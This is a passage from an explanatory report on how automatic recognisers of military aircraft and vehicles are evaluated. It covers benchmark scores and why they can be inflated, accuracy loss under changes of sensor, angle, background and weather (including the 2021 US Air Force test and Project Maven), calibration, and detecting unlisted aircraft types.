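For MAR20, the collection of 20 military types seen from above, Yu and colleagues tested seven detectors with upright boxes and eight with rotated ones. Two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify each, did better than single-pass detectors. Later scores on the same collection range from 70% to 99%:

| Detector | mAP on MAR20 | Source of the figure |
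|---|---|---|
| WS-YOLO | 98.9% | Lei and colleagues |
| YOLO5 | 97.1% | Lei and colleagues |
| YOLOv7 | 90.3% | Quoted by Mukherjee and colleagues |
| ExpertDet | 86.2% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* |
| Oriented R-CNN | 85.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CNTR-YOLO | 70.1% | Quoted by Mukherjee and colleagues |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences between the tests rather than the detectors. CNTR-YOLO is a modified YOLOv5, and the modification is unlikely to have lowered its score by 27 points. Lei and colleagues made their own split of the images and don't state their overlap threshold, whereas Zhang and colleagues used rotated boxes, a threshold of 0.5 and, apparently, the official split.

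The software may also calculate AP differently. Many of Zhang and colleagues' scores for rare ships are exact multiples of one eleventh, such as 9.1%, 27.3% and 54.5%. This suggests an older method that averages precision at eleven recall levels from 0% to 100%. With this method, a detector that finds 99% of a type with no false alarms scores only 90.9%, because its precision counts as zero at the 100% level. Almost none of Zhang and colleagues' aircraft scores are higher than 90.9%.

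Comparisons within one paper are safer, and progress looks modest in them. In one such comparison, ExpertDet scored 0.4 points higher on MAR20 than Oriented R-CNN, which dates from 2021. ExpertDet adds a training exercise in which the network fills in missing words in a description of the aircraft, such as those for its wing shape or number of engines. The other four specialised methods in the comparison all scored below the plain Oriented R-CNN.

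### Which aircraft get confused

The 2025 study of 74 military types by Mukherjee and colleagues in *Defence Science Journal* reports an mAP of 76.4% at 0.5 overlap and 68.7% over 0.5 to 0.95. The modest drop suggests that the detector, YOLOv10, usually places its boxes well and mostly fails by missing aircraft or naming them wrongly. Overall precision was 82% and recall 66.4%, so about a third of the aircraft were missed or got the wrong name. The results vary a lot between types:

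| Type | Precision | Recall | AP at 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95 | 92.6% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| F-15 | 83.3% | 70.6% | 80.3% |
| B-52 | 89.9% | 68.1% | 79.1% |
| Eurofighter Typhoon | 64.9% | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| F-16 | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.1% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the detector mixes up the F-16 and the French Rafale. The Tu-95, with its swept wings and propellers, has few lookalikes.

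The paper is decent evidence that similar fighters are difficult to tell apart, but weaker evidence for any exact score. It doesn't state the size of the test set or how the researchers chose it. The stated precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.73, not the stated 0.687, although an average of separate F1 scores for each aircraft type could be lower. The "average IoU" of 0.764 has the same digits as the mAP, which looks like a mix-up.

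The Typhoon and the F-16 were among the easiest aircraft to recognise in the 2013 test on spotter photographs. According to the *FGVC-Aircraft* poster, the classifier correctly identified 94.1% of the Typhoons and 90.9% of the F-16s, but only 6.1% of the Boeing 737-300s, 11.8% of the Airbus A321s and 12.1% of the 737-400s. The test included many near-identical airliners, very few fighters and no Rafale. How hard an aircraft is to recognise depends heavily on which other types are in the test, so adding a new type can lower the scores of existing ones.

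Zhang and colleagues merged the 20 military types of MAR20 with ten airliner types from FAIR1M and scored the same detections at several levels of detail. With Oriented R-CNN, the mAP was 66.4% for the exact type, 78.5% when they ignored confusions within a group such as narrow-body airliners, 79.5% when only "military" or "civil" had to be right, and 86.7% for finding any aircraft at all. Ignoring confusions within a group gave the largest gain, so most of the naming errors are between similar types. The researchers mention the Boeing 777 and 787, which look very alike from above and which experts tell apart by wingspan and length.

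### How much of a score is luck?

A different set of test photographs would have produced a slightly different score. If a classifier is right with probability p on each of n independent images, about 95% of such tests would give a score within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

FGVC-Aircraft has about 3,333 test images, so for an accuracy of 94% the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 3,333), or 0.8 points. The plain transformer's 90.3% is clearly outside that margin, but the runner-up in Venkataramanan and colleagues' comparison, at 93.6%, is within it. The ±0.2 that they print beside their own score presumably describes variation between repeated training runs. Since every run uses the same test images, the ±0.2 doesn't include how much the score would change with a different set of images.

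Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely by counting the images that only one of them gets right. Readers can't work out these counts from the accuracy percentages alone.

The uncertainty is much larger for a single type. With 33 test images and 90% accuracy, the formula gives a margin of about 10 points either way, but it is crude for so few images. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of roughly 76% to 97% for 30 correct answers out of 33. Each photograph changes the score by about three points, and the 737-300's 6.1% in 2013 came from two correct answers. An air force that cares about one particular bomber should therefore ask how many test images showed it.

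The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Ten photographers took all the pictures in FGVC-Aircraft, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The formula covers only new images of the same kind, since a change of sensor or weather can reduce accuracy by far more than the sampling error.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that an analyst is looking for one type of bomber among 1,000 objects in a set of satellite images, and ten of the objects really are that bomber. The recogniser finds 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of everything else:

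- Correct alarms: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 2% of 990 = 19.8
- Precision: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

Only about a third of the alarms are correct, even though both of the recogniser's percentages sound excellent. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were bombers, the same recogniser would produce 95 correct alarms and 18 false ones, a precision of 84%. With only one bomber, precision would fall to about 5%.

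If ten of 1,000 objects are bombers, the false alarm rate would have to be twenty times lower, at about 0.1%, for nine out of ten alarms to be right. A developer could instead raise the score threshold and accept more missed bombers.

A detector's precision on a benchmark depends on the mix of objects in the test images. Lei and colleagues report a precision of 98.2% on MAR20, where images of military airfields contain an average of nearly six labelled aircraft each. The same detector would have lower precision when searching a whole country, where almost nothing in view is an aircraft, even if it performed just as well on each object.

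### How scores become inflated

If a test image is also in the training set, a network can score well by memorising it. The clearest documented case in satellite imagery is the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a popular dataset for tracing buildings rather than aircraft. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 56,608 of its 60,697 test images (93%) were also in the training set. The 280,741 training images included only 29,338 distinct ones.

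*Data Leakage Detection* (Adimoolam, 2026) then measured the effect on HiSup, a network that traces building outlines. HiSup's AP was 79.7% on test images that were also in the training set and 65.4% on the others. The published score was close to the higher figure because nearly all the test images were copies of training images. The other images may have been somewhat harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap.

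Such extreme overlap is probably rare. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found some overlap in every collection it examined, but only 1.5% to 2% for the ImageNet test images, depending on how strictly one defines a match. Overlap on that scale can raise a score by at most two percentage points, which is still more than the gap between the leading methods on FGVC-Aircraft.

A program that looks for identical files will miss near-copies, such as two satellite images, taken a week apart, of the same bombers parked at the same airfield. Lei and colleagues used their own split of MAR20, and near-copies between its training and test images might explain part of their very high scores, but nobody has shown that they do.

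**Tuning on the test set.** The *FGVC-Aircraft* poster tells researchers to "evaluate once on test". Suppose a team instead tests 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 94%, on the 3,333 test images and publishes the best score. That score would average about 94.8% through luck alone, or somewhat less if the versions make many of the same mistakes. Even if every team follows the rule, methods that happen to suit these photographs, which researchers have used since 2013, are more likely to be published and copied.

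Wrong labels can raise or lower an accuracy score. A network that correctly names a mislabelled aircraft is marked wrong, but if the training set has the same systematic error, the network can learn it and be marked right for the wrong answer. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024) reports that in MTARSI, a collection of satellite images sorted by aircraft type, aircraft of up to ten other types were labelled as airliners, and the same image sometimes appeared under several types. A script found the duplicates, and twelve specialists helped to clean the collection.

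**An average can hide poor scores on some types.** Oriented R-CNN averaged 66.4% on the merged collection of 30 types, but almost none of the types scored near that figure. The average was 84.7% for the 20 military types and 29.8% for the ten airliners. Within those groups, Zhang and colleagues report 88.8% for bombers and 14.8% for regional airliners.

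## Why does accuracy fall when the sensor, angle, place or weather changes?

Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so both sets share the same sensors, airfields, viewing angles and weather. Any of these can change when the network is in use. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training images and the images the network processes in use. In one experiment described below, distribution shift cut accuracy from 97% to 23%.

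Accuracy falls because training strengthens any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it belongs to the aircraft. Suppose every Tu-95 in a collection stands on the pale concrete of one base and every An-12 on the dark asphalt of another. A network can then tell the two types apart by the ground alone. Shadow length would also work if the pictures of each type were taken in different seasons, as would sensor noise if they came from different satellites. A network that relies on the ground would score very well on new pictures of the same types at their usual bases, but would misidentify a Tu-95 parked at the An-12 base.

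### Recognising vehicles by their background

The best-studied case is MSTAR, a collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. US military research agencies released it in the late 1990s. In the standard test, networks train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then classify images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks have scored about 99% on this test for several years.

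*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much of that score depends on the vehicle by blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image. This removes the vehicle and leaves a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Shaya then repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger radar benchmark with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of surroundings. Accuracy is in per cent:

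| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same surroundings as in training | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new surroundings | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

Shaya traces the first warnings about this problem with MSTAR to 2004 and 2005, and the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists it among the dataset's main flaws. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the ground's texture and the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground are similar in the training and test images. Each vehicle may have stood on much the same patch of ground for both sets, but the collection details that could settle this are not public.

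The 73.3% shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. In an experiment that Shaya summarises, Belloni and colleagues tested this more directly by training a classifier on whole MSTAR images and then removing the background from the test images only. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). The blank areas may have caused some of that fall, because the classifier had never seen them in training. Geng and colleagues avoided blank areas by replacing the background with ground from other images, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

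The networks in the last row of the table were trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images of them in factory, urban and woodland scenes. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, because the networks had relied partly on the familiar ground and the unfamiliar ground misled them.

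Even so, the background explains only part of the loss, since accuracy on the "vehicle only" images also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%. These images are 80 by 80 pixels, but the typical vehicle's box is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of each image is still ground and shadow. A tighter crop might have improved accuracy. Nearly four-fifths of the training images also came from a single sandstone scene, so the network had little variety in surroundings to learn from.

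These are ground vehicles, but aircraft collections contain similar shortcuts. In MAR20, for example, some types probably appear at only a few airfields. The collection's labelled boxes would make it easy to black out every aircraft and test how many types a network could still identify from the background alone. According to Shaya, such checks take only two extra training runs.

### A new viewing angle

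A change of angle can reduce accuracy as much as a change of place. ATRNet-STAR includes images taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on images from some of these angles and tested them on the others, using 230 training images per vehicle type for each network. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on new images from that angle. At angles missing from training, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

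Adding more angles to the training images didn't help, because each one took images away from the most useful angle. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while one trained on a mixture of 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%. The result might be different with far more images of each type, but Shaya didn't test that.

Accuracy can also fall when the training images cover some types from fewer angles than others. An air force might have pictures of 30 aircraft types from both shallow and steep angles, but pictures of ten newer types from shallow angles only. Shaya tested this situation with vehicles, using angles of 15 and 60 degrees. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 22.4% of the 60-degree images of the ten types. Adding 60-degree training images of the other 30 types lowered this to 9.0%. The network then labelled 89.5%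 of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of those types.

For the newest and rarest military aircraft, the training set is likely to have the most gaps in the angles covered. The operator knows the angle of each new image, so as a simple precaution the software can compare it with the training angles for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

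### The US Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example is a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It did well when conditions were perfect. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

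Simpson said that the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence implied an accuracy of 90%. He considered this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic recognition.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. The angle alone could have caused a fall of this size, since a 45-degree gap reduced the accuracy of Shaya's radar networks to 26%. But those networks had to choose between 40 types, and the number of choices the Air Force program had isn't public.

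The public accounts also leave out the program's name, the type of sensor (camera, infrared camera or radar), the number of test images and the exact score for the original conditions. The 25% could be the share of reports that were correct or the share of missiles that the program found, and nobody has explained how the 90% was calculated.

Later retellings add errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly describes the weapon as a surface-to-air missile and the confidence score as a "90% confidence interval", which is a statistical range. Air Force Times writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One mentions only a test with different data. The test illustrates distribution shift well, but a general's spoken summary has too little detail to support an exact accuracy figure.

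### Project Maven in the field

More evidence comes from Project Maven, although its published figures concern people, vehicles and buildings, and none of them is specifically for aircraft.

Maven's software first went to the Middle East in December 2017, to examine video from small ScanEagle drones. UAS Vision reported that the software identified about 60% of objects correctly after a few days, and that several updates raised this to about 80% after just over a week. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the same 80% figure and credits Defense One, so the two reports may well share a source.

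Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that its algorithms had become good enough in the desert, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or other objects in snow, or distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%.

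*NYT* (York, 2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, relays Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven falling to 30% in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably also did worse, and doesn't describe the test images or explain how the testers counted a correct answer. Manson's account fits these figures, but she works for Bloomberg, so it isn't independent confirmation. She also says that the Maven team at first had no measurements of human accuracy to compare its algorithms with.

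No comparable official figures for the current system are public. Even the number of US strikes that Maven assisted remains classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

### How tests simulate bad weather

Nobody can order fog for a test, so researchers usually add it to clear images by computer. The benchmark ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the ImageNet test photographs, made this approach standard. It applies a fixed list of corruptions, each at several strengths. Across tests of this kind, common corruptions include:

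- Fog: a pale veil covers the image and reduces contrast.
- Rain and snow: streaks or flakes cover parts of the object.
- Blur: the program mixes each pixel with its neighbours, along a line to imitate movement.
- Noise: the program adds a random number to each pixel value.
- Compression: the program saves the image in a smaller file, which discards fine detail and leaves blocky edges.

The original labels remain valid because the aircraft hasn't moved, and any change in the score must come from the corruption. For C corruptions at S strengths each, the mean performance under corruption is

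mPC = (1 / (C × S)) × Σ P(c, s)

where P(c, s) is the score with corruption c at strength s, and the sum runs over all combinations. The average loss is the score on clear images minus the mPC.

A hypothetical detector might have an mAP of 90% on clear images, but 88%, 84%, 78%, 68% and 52% in five strengths of fog, and 86%, 80%, 70%, 55% and 39% with five strengths of noise. The averages for fog and noise are 74% and 66%, so the mPC is 70%, which is 20 points below the score on clear images. The mPC doesn't show the 39% score, although that might be the figure that matters most to a pilot with a failing camera. It also gives every corruption equal weight, however rare it is at a particular airfield.

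The strength levels in simulated weather tests are also hard to interpret, because "level 3" fog does not correspond to a particular visibility unless someone has calibrated it. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search and rescue, criticises an earlier test with simulated fog, snow, ice and blur for this reason. For drone detection, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) uses ten levels of fog and analyses small drones separately from large ones, because small objects disappear first.

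Some image corruptions reduce accuracy far more than others. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested four networks that outline camouflaged objects in photographs, and scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. In fog, the networks kept about 97% of their original scores. SINet-v2's score fell from 0.734 to 0.632 in rain, 0.566 with noise and 0.549 with motion blur. Fog makes edges fainter but leaves them in place, while blur and noise destroy them. Blur should therefore be especially harmful when a recogniser must distinguish near-identical aircraft variants.

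Which corruptions do the most harm also depends on the sensor. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), reduced contrast seemed to hurt detection in infrared images more than other corruptions did, probably because these images have little contrast to begin with. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) lists several similar tests for satellite and aerial images, including *REOBench* (2025) for large pretrained models.

### Birds in simulated rain, snow and darkness

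An aviation example of such a test comes from Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*. Radar near airports can track birds but can't tell their species, which affects how they fly and how much damage they do in a collision. The researchers trained convolutional networks to name the species from photographs of birds in flight, with separate classifiers for large, medium and small birds. They then altered the test images. Accuracy is in per cent:

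| Condition | Large birds | Medium birds | Small birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.6 | 96.3 | 92.9 |
| Rain, 5% | 96.8 | 95.4 | 92.1 |
| Rain, 50% | 59.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| Snow, 5% | Above 89 | Above 89 | Above 89 |
| Snow, 50% | 46.8 | 31.7 | 50.7 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| Noise, 0.40 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| Brightness cut to 30% | Above 96 | 94.2 | 88.6 |

The percentages for rain and snow are settings in the drawing program and have no fixed relation to real rainfall. The noise values are standard deviations on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

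Light rain barely affected accuracy, while heavy snow reduced it most. The researchers think accuracy fell steeply for medium birds because snowflakes covered parts of them. The medium-bird classifier's task was also harder because it had to distinguish ten species instead of seven.

For each of the three classifiers, the paper reports the same score, to two decimal places, under the heaviest rain and the strongest noise. Such different kinds of damage are very unlikely to produce three matching scores, so one row is probably a copying error. Either row could be wrong, so neither is safe to quote alone.

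The darkness test is the least realistic. The program multiplied every pixel value by the same factor, which leaves the pattern of light and dark almost unchanged. At 30% brightness, an ordinary image still has about 77 of its 256 levels of grey. A real camera at dusk needs a longer exposure, which blurs a flying bird, or amplifies a weak signal, which adds noise. The classifiers therefore withstood dimming of daylight pictures, but may not do as well at night.

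The same researchers trained another classifier to separate birds from aircraft, and it got all 480 test images right. The bird pictures came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and the aircraft pictures from three other collections, so the network could have learned differences in photographic style between the collections as well as real differences between birds and aircraft. The weather tests didn't include this classifier.

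### Which remedies help?

The most obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of images, which works best when the added images resemble those the recogniser will meet. Shaya's angle experiment suggests that 100 pictures from the right angle help more than 100 spread over several wrong ones. But the right images are hard to get. Defense One points out that a developer of driverless cars can simply photograph more pedestrians, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce.

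**Removing the background.** When the images showed only the vehicle, the accuracy of Shaya's networks in new surroundings rose eight points to 30.8%, close to the best published result for comparable networks on that test (33.6%). But the dataset supplied the boxes marking each vehicle. A working recogniser would first need a detector to find the vehicle, and the detector may also be less reliable in new surroundings. Pasting vehicles or aircraft onto many different backgrounds during training avoids this problem. Shaya proposes this as a next step but has not tested it.

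**Larger pretrained models.** Shaya tested whether pretraining on radar images makes a network pay more attention to the vehicle, using SARATR-X, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, six points more than the network pretrained on everyday photographs, so it was even better at using the background. On whole images in new surroundings, it scored 16.8% and the other network scored 22.8%. The benchmark's official results reverse that order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for the other network, so their ranking probably depends on the details of training. Both sets of results show that radar pretraining didn't solve the problem.

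*WiSE-OD* combines a detector's weights from before and after fine-tuning on infrared images. The combined detector was more stable than either version alone as the image corruptions grew stronger. This suggests that fine-tuning can discard useful features, and that some of what is lost can be recovered without new images.

Training on images with simulated fog or noise usually improves results on the same kind of fog or noise, but it can reduce accuracy on clear images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* examines this trade-off for drones. Choosing between networks can involve a similar trade-off. In *COD10K-C*, RobustCODLite's score fell only 0.021 in rain, from 0.685 on clear images to 0.664, while SINet-v2 scored 0.632 in rain. But SINet-v2 scored above 0.685 even in fog, so it would be the better choice for an airport with little rain.

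Whether the gains carry over to real weather depends on how closely the simulation copies the physical process. They should carry over best for compression and low resolution, because software can degrade a clear image almost exactly as a data link does. Sensor noise is also fairly easy to imitate if the developer has measured it on the real camera.

Fog is harder because it thickens with distance. In the usual physical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

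t = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance and β describes the density of the fog, and pale scattered light replaces the rest. Seen from a satellite directly overhead, all aircraft on an airfield are about equally far away, so an even veil is a reasonable imitation. From the cockpit of a landing aircraft, the far end of the runway fades before the near end, and training on an even veil could give misleading results.

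Snow is probably the least useful kind of simulated weather for overhead images. The bird study simulated falling flakes, but Maven's algorithms had to find vehicles in a snow-covered landscape. Snow can also cover an aircraft's wings and markings, and adding white dots to a picture of a summer airfield reproduces neither effect.

The proper check is to test the same network in both simulated and real weather. *AegisBench* describes HazyDet, which allows this by combining synthetic haze with real foggy photographs taken by drones. ACDC contains real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For aircraft, researchers could make a modest start by scoring the snowy scenes in RarePlanes separately.

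Maven has the best record of retraining in the field. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how US forces in 2022 gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover, although she gives no final figure. Retraining requires fresh images of the new objects in the new place, people to label them and time to train, and it must be repeated after each move. Manson told The Wire China that the delay would matter most in the opening days of a war.

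## What happens with an aircraft the system has never seen, or one that is disguised?

When a recogniser meets an aircraft type that isn't on its list, every name it can output is wrong. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested YOLO11, a common detector, on transports missing from the 20 military types in the MAR20 dataset. According to *Keypoint Detection-Based Aircraft Fine-Grained Recognition for High-Resolution Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2025), YOLO11 labelled the European A400M and the Russian Il-76 as American C-17s. It labelled the An-12 as a P-3C, a patrol aircraft that also has straight wings and four propeller engines, and did not detect the huge An-22 at all.

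These mistakes are to be expected because softmax can give nearly 100% probability to a listed type that shares most of its features with the unlisted aircraft. In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) call such errors, which often come with high confidence, the "familiarity trap". An analyst who sees a C-17 reported at a Russian air base would suspect a mistake, but a program that only adds up the reports would count it.

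### When does 90% mean 90%?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1. Few answers in a test have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into ranges called bins. Here is an invented test with 100 pictures of listed aircraft:

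| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 40 | 80% | 14 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of pictures in bin m and n is the total. Here it is (20 × 5 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 14) / 100 = 11 points. This classifier is slightly too cautious in the lowest bin and most overconfident in the highest, where users are least likely to check.

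Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 were usually overconfident. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the error measure by raising the network's confidence. Accuracy and calibration can improve together, however. On FGVC-Aircraft, the October 2026 classifier that learned from text descriptions was more accurate and better calibrated than an ordinary transformer.

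A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number, T, before softmax. The developer chooses T on labelled images that weren't used to adjust the weights. With T = 2, the scores of 3, 2 and 0 from the earlier Tu-95 example become 1.5, 1 and 0, and the Tu-95's share falls from 70.5% to 54.7%. The ranking of the types stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

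Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem of unlisted aircraft, because the images used to choose T normally show only listed types. Suppose someone adds 25 pictures of an unlisted type to the invented test, and the classifier misidentifies each one with 94% confidence. The top bin now has 40 correct answers out of 75, and the calibration error rises from 11 to 27.6 points. Distribution shift can have a similar effect, as in the US Air Force test of 2021.

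### How can a recogniser answer "unknown"?

In open-set recognition, the software also calculates a familiarity score S for each image. It reports the best-matching type if S is at least a threshold θ, and "unknown" otherwise.

The simplest familiarity score is the top softmax share, S = max p_i. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, propose using the top class score before softmax, S = max z_i, which shows whether all the scores were low. The energy score combines the scores of all K classes:

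E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Low energy means strong evidence for at least one listed type, so the familiarity score is S = −E. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the energy score is easy to compute and has no extra settings to tune. The Tu-95 and the fuel truck from the softmax example, which had class scores of 3, 2 and 0 and of −1, −2 and −4, show the difference:

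| Familiarity score | Tu-95 | Fuel truck |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax share | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Top class score | 3 | −1 |
| Negative energy | 3.35 | −0.65 |

No threshold on the softmax share can separate the two, but a threshold of 2 on either of the other scores accepts the bomber and rejects the truck. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a picture from a known class and a picture of a house number had top softmax shares of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. However, an unlisted bomber that closely resembles a Tu-95 may produce high class scores, and then the energy score won't reject it either.

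Another approach compares the features of the new image with those of the training images. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists several versions, including the Mahalanobis distance:

d = min over c of √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

where f is the list of features of the new image, μ_c is the average for type c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. Suppose that there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An offset of 2 then counts as one unit of distance in the first feature and as four in the second. A simpler version uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image, such as the fifth nearest. Since a large distance means an unfamiliar image, S = −d.

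*OSAD* (2024), a paper on aircraft in radar images, describes further methods, some of which generate artificial unknowns for training. Others use a network to reconstruct each image and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unknown.

Every method needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches more unknown aircraft but also rejects more known ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 aircraft belong to unlisted types:

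| Threshold | Unknown aircraft caught | Unknown aircraft missed | Known aircraft rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Medium | 13 | 7 | 98 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 392 |

Only 13 of the 111 aircraft rejected at the medium threshold are unknown. The medium threshold catches five more unknown aircraft than the low one, but it also rejects 78 more known aircraft. An analyst might accept having to check the extra rejections, but a pilot with seconds to decide could not.

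Researchers usually summarise the trade-off over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of unknown aircraft caught against the share of known aircraft rejected. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen known aircraft gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50%, and the invented example gives about 85%.

### Results on unfamiliar aircraft

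Vaze and colleagues built a benchmark that includes FGVC-Aircraft. Networks learn 50 of its 100 variants, and the other 50 serve as unknowns, divided into easy and hard sets by their similarity to the known variants. These are some of the AUROC scores:

| Training method | Familiarity score | Easy unknowns | Hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Top class score | 85.2% | 73.7% |
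| SpHOR | Top class score | 91.5% | 81.1% |
| SpHOR | Class scores and features combined | 93.1% | 83.1% |
| ConOSR with SmoothOperator | Top class score | 86.1% | 77.5% |

The first three rows come from the 2025 paper by Bahavan and colleagues. Their method, SpHOR, blends pairs of training images and trains the model to move the features of these ambiguous blends away from the centres of the known classes. This leaves more room between the classes for unknown types.

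The last row is from *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), which tests an addition to SpHOR and three other training methods. The addition is based on label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct type at, for example, 80% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the other types. SmoothOperator applies more smoothing to images that the network already separates clearly and less to ambiguous ones. The advertised gain of "up to 4.7%" is the relative increase from 64.5 to 67.5 in a score that combines naming known aircraft with rejecting unknown ones. When added to ConOSR, SmoothOperator did not improve the detection of hard unknowns, where the AUROC was 77.6% without it and 77.5% with it.

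The newer scores are lower partly because the set-up differs. In the 2026 paper, SpHOR itself scored only 85.9% and 76.9% with the top class score. The 2026 network had been pretrained on photographs of places, whereas the 2025 network had been pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet includes airliners and warplanes, so it might have made some of the "unknown" aircraft familiar to the network. But SpHOR scored 89.7% and 81.5% in 2025 without any pretraining, so other training details must matter too.

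An ordinary classifier that is more accurate on known classes may also be better at detecting unknowns. On small collections of digits and everyday objects, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC. The aircraft results in the 2025 paper are less consistent. A network trained to group images of the same variant was more accurate on known variants than the ordinary classifier (88.9% against 80.2%) and better at detecting hard unknowns (79.9% against 73.7%), but slightly worse at detecting easy unknowns (83.0% against 85.2%).

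Even at SpHOR's 83.1%, the software rates a hard unknown as more familiar than a known aircraft in about one pair out of six. That is good enough to help an analyst decide which images to check first, but not to reject unlisted aircraft automatically.

On satellite images, *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* used distances between features. Its networks learned from groups of three images, two of one type and one of another. For each group, training reduces

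max(d_same − d_different + margin, 0)

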